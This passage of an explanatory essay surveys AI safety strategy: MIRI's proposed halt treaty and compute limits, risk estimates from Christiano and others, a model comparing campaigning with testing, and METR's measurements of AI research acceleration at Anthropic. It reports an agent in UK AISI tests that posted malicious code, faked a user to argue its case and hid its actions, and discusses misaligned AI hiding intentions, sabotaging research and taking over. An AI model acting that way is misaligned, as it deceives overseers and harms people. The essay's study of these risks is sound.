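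MIRI also worries that politicians, who build coalitions by compromising, could weaken a bill intended to prevent extinction until it only requires some paperwork. Most policies still bring some benefit when weakened, but MIRI thinks that a law which slows only one company, or covers only one country, would leave someone else to build the system that kills everyone. It expects politicians to pass strong enough laws only if they understand that their own children would otherwise die.

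As a smaller step in the meantime, MIRI asks governments and AI companies to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers, records of where chips are and chain of command they would need to stop dangerous AI development quickly. MIRI hopes that people who oppose a full ban might support it, because it would also help with lesser emergencies. The off switch would save lives only if governments used it in time, so MIRI presents it as preparation for a halt, not a replacement for one.

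The strategy also lists work that MIRI leaves to others. MIRI does not organise protests, though some staff attend them as individuals. It also does not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because it thinks it would be too late by the time anyone could demonstrate the worst ones.

The campaign continued in September 2026, when Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, urged readers of the news site Zeteo to heed the warning signs and act. That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, according to the weekly roundup *AI 185 Preference Cascade*.

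### What the draft agreement would ban

The proposed treaty that MIRI's governance team published in November 2025 would begin with the United States and China. They would form an Executive Council that acts only when its members agree, and a technical body would do the daily work. Other countries could join the treaty, and only member countries would be allowed to own large numbers of AI chips.

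Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit the amount of computation, counted in basic arithmetic operations. They measure computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, a chip made for AI. The times in the table assume 16 of these chips running at half their maximum speed.

| Operations used in training | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
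|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report in advance; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than two years |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that already exists | Banned | More than ten weeks |

Suppose a company wanted to repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. The original training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the upper limit, so the agreement would ban a repeat. With 10,000 H100s the company could finish in less than four days, but inspectors would be watching a cluster of that size. With 16 chips, the most it could keep without inspection, it would need about six years. People could keep using the original DeepSeek-V3 because its developer has already released it publicly.

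A university lab that trained a small model on 16 H100s for five days would use about 7 × 10²¹ operations and would not have to tell anyone. A ten-day run would pass 10²² operations, so the lab would need approval before starting. It would have to hand over its code and data for review and use only training methods on an approved list. The technical body could grant exceptions to these limits for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

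Limits on computation alone would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. The agreement would therefore also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on more efficient AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites. The five-day university run would be illegal if its purpose was to develop a way to train general-purpose models with much less computation. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the limits effective.

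### How countries would check on one another

Under the agreement, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into facilities that inspectors can visit. They would list the chips' locations and, if possible, serial numbers, and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to a well-funded university lab's cluster, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The chips would still belong to their owners, who could use them remotely.

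The largest sites would be easy to find because satellites can spot a data centre with 10,000 chips by its size, heat and power supply. Small clusters are much harder to locate. The treaty sets a limit of 120 days, but Scher and colleagues' timetable allows two years to find the last of them. They also think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China already. New chips would be easier to follow because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines needed to produce them.

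Inspectors would then have to make sure that nobody was using the chips for banned training. Owners could still run existing models, carry out approved training or do work unrelated to AI. With the methods of 2025, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model, so slow cables could prevent training but still let owners run models. Inspectors could also check with cameras, power measurements and site visits. If the technical body could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to turn them off.

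Research is easier to hide than a data centre, but the team estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. The team also proposes asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

A member that suspected cheating could ask for a "challenge inspection", which would give inspectors access to a site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. In the hardest cases, the two countries would therefore depend on their own spies and satellites, and on each other's fear of getting caught.

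The agreement also allows members to use force. They would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans against a country or group trying to build superintelligence. If those failed, they could sabotage the target's computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They would have to explain each attack publicly and stop once the threat had gone. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but this would not bind countries that had never joined. A member could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters. The remaining members could still attack it if it returned to banned work.

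### When the halt would end

The agreement has no expiry date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. They suggest that governments could lift it once researchers had been successfully solving alignment problems for years and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. The world would also need strong protection against misuse, and any new AI development would take place in a cautious project under global monitoring. Governments might add other conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment.

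These conditions don't fit easily with MIRI's argument against tests. During a halt, researchers could build their track record only on systems weaker than superintelligence, and MIRI denies that success on those systems shows that a stronger one is safe. MIRI thinks a good enough theory could in principle link results on weaker systems to the safety of a stronger one, but people could really test that theory only once, on a superintelligence that had a real chance to take over. So even a long and successful halt would end with a judgement that might be wrong. Supporters of a halt can reply that people would make this judgement with much better knowledge and without competitors rushing them.

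### The limits its authors admit

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for their agreement and that it would have serious drawbacks. People would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. They argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power more than the agreement would.

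MIRI answers the objection about political will by saying that many policies look impossible until they suddenly happen. A near miss, a public outcry or better-informed officials could each change what governments are willing to do. Its team also describes how countries might reach a halt gradually. The United States and China could first promise not to start AI cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals, then warn each other before large training runs, and later test inspection methods together. MIRI refuses to accept smaller measures like these as substitutes for a halt, but in this plan each would prepare for the next.

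Progress in algorithms could undo the agreement even if governments signed it. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a company could train a model as good as DeepSeek-V3 within the upper limit after one year. After a little more than five years, anyone with 16 H100s could do it in about a week without reporting it. The technical body could lower the limits, but eventually it would have to monitor home computers, which the team considers impractical and wrong. The research ban is meant to prevent this, but a single discovery could still overtake the limits without warning. The Transformer, for example, brought about two years' worth of progress at once.

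The team also wrote the agreement on the assumption that AI models could not yet speed up AI research much. If models could already do so, inspectors would have to monitor how people used them as well as what people trained, and the team warned that this might become impossible. By September 2026 that assumption looked much less safe. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) described AI agents that could complete software tasks lasting hours and a model that could hack as well as a national government. OpenAI also forecast that AI might soon take over its research. The longer MIRI needs to persuade governments, the less likely it is that its 2025 draft treaty would still be strict enough.

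## How estimates of alignment difficulty and risk lead to each strategy

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon. In September 2026, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Christiano's estimate includes the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence in that time, while MIRI was estimating what will happen if somebody does.

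### The published estimates

People who worried about AI already disagreed widely about the risk in March 2023. *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) listed some of their estimates. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave 2%, Christiano gave 10–20%, and Yudkowsky seemed to think the risk was above 90%. The average for people working on alignment was about 30%.

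Christiano published a fuller set of guesses the same year, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* presents as diagrams. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for a takeover by the smarter AI that those systems build. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would somehow ruin its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. This figure is higher because people could also ruin the future without an AI takeover. He warned that the numbers were very rough, and that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another.

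Christiano's September 2026 estimates, 4% over one year and 15% over three, were "all-things-considered", so they presumably allow for the chance that developers slow down or governments step in. His earlier estimate of 22% had no deadline, while the 15% covers only three years, so the lower number doesn't show that he became more optimistic.

Christiano sounded more alarmed in November, when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he opened by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, and told the audience that nothing else he would say mattered more. He meant that AI systems would be running the world in pursuit of their own goals, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. If development continued as fast as possible, he thought the chance of this within three years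 was "something like a coin flip". He hoped the real risk was lower, because governments might intervene. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) also quoted him as seeing "meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months".

A week later Christiano told Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. Constantin (2026) reported this remark under the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, which is more precise than what he said. September's 4% was already proportionally closer to 10% than to 1%, so Christiano could have said the same thing then. Still, his estimate had probably risen. He told the Toronto audience that the previous three to six months had been extremely alarming to people following the field closely, and Constantin reports that he pointed to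 hundreds of mathematical results AI systems had produced in about a month.

MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence while they know roughly as little about alignment as they do now. This claim does not depend on when superintelligence is built, and MIRI is much less certain about timing. When it posted the same text on the forum LessWrong in August 2025, it did not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but said it would be only moderately surprised if such AI were still twenty years away.

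### Risk by a date and risk once superintelligence exists

Splitting the risk into two factors makes the two sides easier to compare. If only a superintelligence could take over, and it would do so quickly, the risk for the coming year is the chance that someone builds one that year multiplied by the chance that it then takes over.

Suppose two forecasters both think a superintelligence would have a 90% chance of taking over. One sees a 5% chance that somebody builds one within a year, and the other sees a 33% chance. They would report risks of 4.5% and about 30%. They disagree only about timing, but a reader might conclude from these figures that they disagree about how hard alignment is.

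In November, Christiano told Patel there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. By a rough calculation, if the risk of takeover at that speed is significantly more than 10%, superintelligence would have to lead to takeover significantly more than 30% of the time. The coin flip in Toronto suggests a higher figure, 50% if superintelligence were certain to arrive within three years and about 71% if the chance of that were only 70%.

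These are calculations from round numbers he gave in conversation, and they could be wrong in either direction. A system weaker than superintelligence might be able to take over, which would make the true figure lower. A superintelligence might also arrive within the year but take over later, which would make it higher.

### How close the two sides are now

Christiano wrote that if alignment does not become more robust before superintelligence arrives, humans would "permanently lose control of it", and most people could then die. So he and MIRI now expect much the same outcome, at least about loss of control, if alignment methods stay roughly as they are.

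Christiano's view seems to have hardened since 2023. He said then that the chance of a takeover by human-built systems might be about 50% if nobody tried to prevent one, and that nobody had yet persuaded him that takeover was a very strong default. The comparison isn't exact, because superintelligence is more extreme than the powerful AI he was discussing then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thought that the danger Christiano now describes is close to what Christiano might have described in 2016, except that it could arrive much sooner.

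The two sides still disagree about what happens after humans lose control. MIRI expects everyone to die. In 2023 Christiano estimated an 11% chance that an AI takeover would kill most people within ten years of powerful AI, half his estimate for takeover itself. In Toronto he called it "reasonably likely" that many people would die, and said that humans would no longer decide their own future even if they survived. This disagreement does little to explain the choice of strategy, because both sides think preventing a takeover is worth enormous effort.

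They disagree more about whether alignment will improve in time. MIRI thinks a solution could take generations, while Christiano still thinks today's methods would probably be good enough in principle if developers used them well. According to Patel's summary of the November interview, Christiano thinks better ways of grading AI behaviour will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. This is compatible with his view that today's methods would probably be good enough, since several approaches together could do better than any one of them, but neither view is very reassuring.

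### A simple model of the choice

If the risk were all that mattered, people with such similar fears might be expected to do similar work. But someone choosing how to spend their time also needs to know how much they could change. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, lists three abilities that make it easier to develop advanced AI safely: making new systems safe, judging how risky the next step is, and holding back when necessary. A simple model can combine them. It uses three probabilities:

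- h is the chance of a halt
- a is the chance that humanity survives if there is a halt
- r is the chance that humanity survives if there isn't one

"Survives" here means getting through the arrival of superintelligence, or avoiding it altogether, without a permanent loss of control. The overall chance of survival, S, is then:

S = h·a + (1 − h)·r

A campaigner tries to increase h. Raising h by a small amount Δh increases the probability of survival by (a − r)Δh. This gain is large when a halt would make people much safer, and zero when they would be just as safe without one.

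A tester who helps developers find and fix problems increases r instead. Raising it by Δr makes survival more likely by (1 − h)Δr, because better safeguards help in this model only if there is no halt. But test results can also alarm the public and governments. If they raise the chance of a halt by Δk, the tester gains another (a − r)Δk. (The exact formula also subtracts ΔrΔk, which is small enough to ignore.)

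The following three cases use invented figures. In each, the chance of a halt is 5%, and a campaigner can raise it by one percentage point, so h = 0.05 and Δh = 0.01.

| Invented case | a | r | Δr | Δk | Gain from campaigning | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.0075 | 0.0019 |
| Lower risk | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0015 | 0.0095 |
| High risk, and test results make a halt more likely | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.0075 | 0.0079 |

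In the first case, humanity has a 5% chance without a halt and an 80% chance with one. The campaigner improves humanity's chance by 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0075, or 0.75 percentage points. The tester can make AI only slightly safer and improves it by 0.95 × 0.002 = 0.0019, or 0.19 percentage points, so campaigning is about four times as useful.

In the second case, humanity has a 75% chance even without a halt, so a halt would improve its chances by only 15 percentage points. The tester can also do more to improve safeguards, perhaps because the problems are easier to fix. As a result, testing is about six times as useful as campaigning.

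In the third case the risk is as high as in the first, but test results help to bring about a halt. The tester raises the chance of a halt by 0.8 percentage points, which adds 0.75 × 0.008, or 0.006, to the tester's gain. This makes testing slightly better than campaigning, and about three-quarters of its value comes from making a halt more likely. If the tester raised the chance of a halt by only 0.7 percentage points, campaigning would be better again.

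Someone who thinks extinction is very likely has reason to prefer campaigning only if they also believe a halt would work. If a halt in the first case raised the chance of survival to only 20%, perhaps because countries cheated or ended it too soon, campaigning would gain 0.0015, and testing would gain more even without any help from politics. A lower estimate of the risk doesn't settle the choice either. In the second case, if testers could raise r by only 0.001, they would gain just under 0.001, and campaigning would be the better choice.

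A lower estimate also doesn't mean that the danger is tolerable. In *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it*, a speaker who put the risk of takeover at 10–20% admitted losing sight of how "objectively terrible" that was after spending so much time arguing with more pessimistic people. Conversations with Barnes and Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had helped correct this.

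In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) published estimates that resemble a and r. They put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, which assumes the most political will, and 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Despite this gap, Greenblatt recommended concentrating on Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company works to reduce the risk with a limited share of the company's computing power. In terms of the model, even a very large difference between a and r is of little use to somebody who has almost no chance of changing h.

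The choice therefore depends on Δh, Δr and Δk as well as on the size of the risk, and nobody has measured any of them.

### What the model leaves out

The three effects also vary from person to person. Whatever they think of the risk, someone who is good at finding flaws in software may have much more to offer as a tester than as a lobbyist, while a well-known speaker may do more good as a lobbyist. The number of people already doing each job matters too, because the next tester may add less than the first. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated how to divide money and effort between the two kinds of work. They began with different views, and each persuaded the other on many points.

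The model includes only the intended effects. If outside testing made companies look more trustworthy than they are, it could reduce the chance of a halt. In the first case, a reduction of 0.3 percentage points would mean a loss of 0.00225, compared with the tester's gain of 0.0019 from better safeguards, so the testing would do more harm than good.

A halt could also cause harms that are not included in the model. It could delay useful technology, and governments might never allow development to restart. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people worry too much about this. Grace argues that people are unlikely to forget about advanced AI for ever if it would be so valuable, and that the harm from too much regulation would be tiny compared with the harm from too little. This argument is persuasive if the risk is high, but less so to someone who thinks humanity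 would probably be fine without a halt and who expects AI to save many lives.

Others reject the whole calculation because they think it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that anyone doing so should stop unless they have an extremely good reason, and ideally should urge others to stop too. A person who accepts this might refuse a job at an AI company even if taking it would slightly improve humanity's chances. The objection applies most clearly to people who make models more capable, and less clearly to an outside evaluator, who doesn't build the models but may help a company continue. Christiano falls between the two because he helps oversee a company that is building them.

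### One chance or many

People choose such different values for r and Δr largely because they disagree about whether researchers can learn how to control a superintelligence by working with weaker AI. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2022. The argument resumed after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* criticises the book for assuming a sharp threshold between ordinary AI and superintelligence.

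In the discussion of *A non-review*, an alignment researcher predicted a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and trusted with more responsibility. The first might do an intern's work, later ones a junior employee's, and eventually models might manage teams of other models. The researcher argued that it would be strange if these models hid their bad intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks, so people should see failures of increasing size long before one could kill everyone. Disaster could still follow if people explained those failures away, but they would have missed many chances to prevent it.

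In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI will at some point become able to kill everyone if it chooses, however gradually it improves. They argue that nobody can safely test alignment methods under those conditions.

Researchers could try to imitate those conditions, for example by tricking an AI into thinking it had a weapon that could kill its operators and training it not to use the weapon. But an AI they could fool this way would understand its situation much less well than a more capable AI that had designed a real weapon. Predictions based on what happens inside an AI would rely on a theory that was just as untested.

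Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with physics before Einstein. Newton's laws had made excellent predictions for a wide range of problems, with only a few small anomalies, such as a slight unexplained change in Mercury's orbit. But anyone who relied on those laws to send a package to a distant planet at nearly the speed of light would have failed. The huge amount of evidence for the laws all came from lower speeds.

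One commenter on *A non-review* accepted that the two situations were different but doubted that the difference had to matter, since a machine made in America usually works in Australia. This is a good reply to the general argument, which shows that alignment methods could fail in the new situation but not how likely they are to fail. Another commenter answered that an AI able to take over has a reason to betray people that a weaker AI mostly lacks. That makes failure more likely than it is for the machine, but doesn't establish a probability. The same commenter wondered whether the two sides just had different intuitions.

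Whether people get a warning before an AI takes over depends partly on how patient a misaligned AI would be. An AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway if it expected developers to replace it with a more powerful one that had different goals. If it failed, people would be warned. But if it was equally happy for a later AI to take over, it could behave well and wait. The alignment researcher thought such patience was unlikely because a model would have to both care about long-term power and identify with its successors.

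Recent models have not always been patient. In Toronto, Christiano described an incident from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude. Field reports that the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete its task. When a human obstructed it, the agent created a fake user to argue that its request was reasonable, and tried to hide what it had done.

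The gradual view predicts visible failures like this one. The failure is weaker evidence that fixing such problems will make a superintelligence safe. A critic of the gradual view could say that an AI clever enough to take over wouldn't make such obvious mistakes, and one commenter has argued this about current AI in general. But almost no observation of today's models could count against that argument.

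Another sceptic said that either of two results would make them more hopeful about the companies' plans, though it probably wouldn't change their overall view. Developers could show that today's models almost never lie, delete people's code or refuse reasonable requests, since companies say they can control these problems. Or researchers could fully explain the workings of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model by current standards. Someone else warned that lower failure rates might only look like progress.

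People on the testing side also disagree with MIRI about how easy it is to find a dangerous AI early. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog argued that if an early human-level system was misaligned enough to cause irreparable harm, researchers could probably detect this with a known technique before the harm occurred. The author thought people could "muddle through" without a deep understanding of how such systems work. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, another supplement to the book, that warning signs are useless to people who don't know how to respond. This objection is strongest against the hope that researchers will fix each problem as it appears. It is weaker if an alarming result can persuade governments to stop development, because governments can do that without knowing how to fix the AI.

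In a November 2026 discussion, AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about how well future AI would treat people and how much anyone can infer from current AI mostly seeming nice (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while Erdil put it at only about 20%, but they agreed that the world needs a sensible plan.

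Someone who can't decide between the two views can average them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that humanity's chance of survival without a halt, r, is 75% if lessons from weaker AI carry over and 5% if they don't. At even odds, r is 40%. If humanity's chance of survival with a halt is 80%, raising the chance of a halt by one percentage point raises the overall chance of survival by 0.4 points. If the chance of a halt is 5%, a tester would have to raise r by about 0.42 points to do as much good.

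### Whether AI can do the alignment research

Researchers may not have to solve the hardest problems themselves. Patel summarizes Christiano's position as the hope that AI systems will find a way to control superintelligence while they are rapidly improving AI. *A non-review* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for treating AI as either too weak to help much or too dangerous to use. There could be a period in between when AI is capable enough to help and safe enough to use, and the longer it lasts, the better the chances of success without a halt.

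Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment methods for weaknesses, supports using AI in this way but doesn't think it will be enough. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he considers most current models fairly well aligned, but people can still read what these models do and judge whether it is acceptable. Once a model does work that no human understands, people will no longer have a reliable way to find and correct its mistakes.

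The misaligned behaviour researchers have found so far is also relatively easy to recognise. Models have often written their bad intentions into their reasoning, but Hubinger expects more capable models to hide them better.

At the beginning of 2024 Hubinger had estimated the chance of catastrophic problems from three sources:

- Training a model to predict text might create a system with harmful goals of its own. Hubinger gave this 5–10%, and has since lowered it to 1–5%.
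- Further training with rewards might accidentally bring out a harmful personality that the model had learned to imitate. Hubinger gave this 10–15%.
- Training a model on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, might reward it for gathering money and power. Hubinger gave this 20–25%, and still considers it the most worrying.

When Hubinger wrote, developers had not yet done much of the third kind of training, so the good behaviour of existing models was little evidence that such training would be safe. Hubinger suggested that alignment might be about as hard as the Apollo programme, which was very difficult but could be achieved by a large, well-organised effort.

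Hubinger's preferred plan is to make as much progress as possible before reaching the hard problems, then use the best available AI to help solve them. To prepare, researchers can build "model organisms", which are models they deliberately make misaligned to study them. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* compares these to the fruit flies biologists use. Researchers can also restrict what an AI research assistant can do, so that even a misaligned one has trouble sabotaging the work.

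Hubinger thinks developers may eventually need a training method they trust to produce an aligned model even though they can't fully check the result. This is close to the situation that worries MIRI, in which developers have only one chance. Hubinger hopes careful experiments on model organisms could justify that trust, while Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody has a good enough theory to apply the results to a superintelligence.

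Developers who use AI for the research also have to align the AI researcher before they can rely on it, which might require solving some of the problems they wanted it to solve. They would still need people who understood those problems well enough to direct the work and judge the results. Even a trustworthy AI researcher could need more time than racing companies would give it, so slowing the race could improve humanity's chances even if governments never agreed to a halt.

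## Whether testing gives warnings that developers act on

In 2026 outside evaluators detected important changes inside AI companies, though sometimes months after the companies had noticed them. The evaluators have shown much less success in getting a developer or government to act on their warnings.

### Tests that models outgrow

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. Testers give a model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and compare its results with how long people need for the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a person would need for a task that the model has an even chance of completing. According to The Decoder, for example, a person needs about 45 minutes to train a simple program to sort items into categories, and about four hours to train an image model that resists attempts to fool it.

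METR has few tasks long enough to measure the best models. When it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. With so few, one more success or failure could shift the estimate considerably, so METR does not give precise figures for models with estimates above 16 hours.

The scale is also uneven. METR's method assumes that each tenfold increase in human working time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's assumption holds fairly well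 above 30 minutes, which is reassuring about recent models, but METR has the fewest tasks at the longest durations.

In November 2026 METR added tasks that it expected to take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the results and warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research and development were becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

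Developers improve models partly by rewarding them for success, which is easiest when a computer can check the answer. A computer can check a proof or a piece of code at once, but it may take months to find out whether a new direction in research works. This difference matters to developers who hope that AI will do their alignment research, since much of that work also depends on judgement.

Sceptics think that even the results on checkable tasks mislead people. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google had published about how their own staff use AI. For the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as Google's. Those estimates came from converting models' scores on another index into METR's time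 horizons, so the comparison counts more against people who extrapolate from METR's chart than against METR's own measurements. But it is a good reason not to assume that a model with a horizon of several days can work alone for that long.

Anthropic has had similar trouble with its own tests. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning models scored too near the top for the tests to measure further progress. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before.

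### Measuring the speed of research inside Anthropic

If AI is speeding up AI research, a company's models should also improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. They did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

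Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evidence that METR could publish comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
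| AECI scores, under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

If the main figure is right, Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its old pace. But the confidence interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the estimate can fall to 1.1 or rise to 2.9 if the analyst changes one assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Anthropic had also made fairly slow progress before late 2025, which could make the later increase look bigger than it was. METR based its overall judgement on further evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted.

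METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

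If a company's overall progress doubled, the speed-up for its researchers would be much larger than twofold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) divides progress into two parts, more training computation and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. For the total to double from two units to four while computation still contributes one, better methods must contribute three. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment, and she made this calculation in a personal capacity.

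Researchers need both their own labour and computers for experiments to find better methods. Cotra's simple model gives the two equal weight:

P = √(L × C)

Here P is the rate at which researchers find better methods, L is their effective labour and C is the computation available for experiments. If C stays the same, tripling P takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for some uncertainty about the increase in P, Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times as much. The easiest ideas also run out sooner when research speeds up, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times as much.

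This is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, where on average they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. But they voted with emoji reactions in a chat program, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on the pace of progress having doubled. If it had sped up by a factor of only 1.3, which METR would not have found surprising, better methods would have to contribute 1.6 units, and the same formula would give about 2.6 times as much labour.

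METR's assessment shows what inside access can add. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change of pace. Scores from unreleased models made that conclusion much harder to defend. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised, including METR, whose team had not expected much acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times, so METR was partly confirming what the company had already disclosed.

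### The warning threshold

Anthropic's July 2026 policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company reaches it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the change came from AI rather than from more computing power or some other input.

On 14 August Anthropic published a risk report on models that existed by 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found a true figure above two plausible. METR used numbers from the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration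 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, because an early warning threshold is useful only if models cross it before the danger becomes serious.

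Anthropic was moving toward the same view, and wrote that week in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment and the policy, Cotra thought the company already had. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that he shared many of METR's conclusions but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

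METR therefore found something that the public version of the company's report had understated, and news outlets reported the result the same day, including Scripps News in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But METR's review appeared almost four months after 15 July. At twice its earlier pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months' worth of progress in that time. Cotra warned that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, which would leave very little time for delays this long.

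The episode also shows that a precise threshold is hard to apply when the measurements are rough. Estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, so readers can disagree about whether Anthropic has passed a factor of two. This is the "grey zone" that Karnofsky expected companies to enter.

### The investigation at OpenAI

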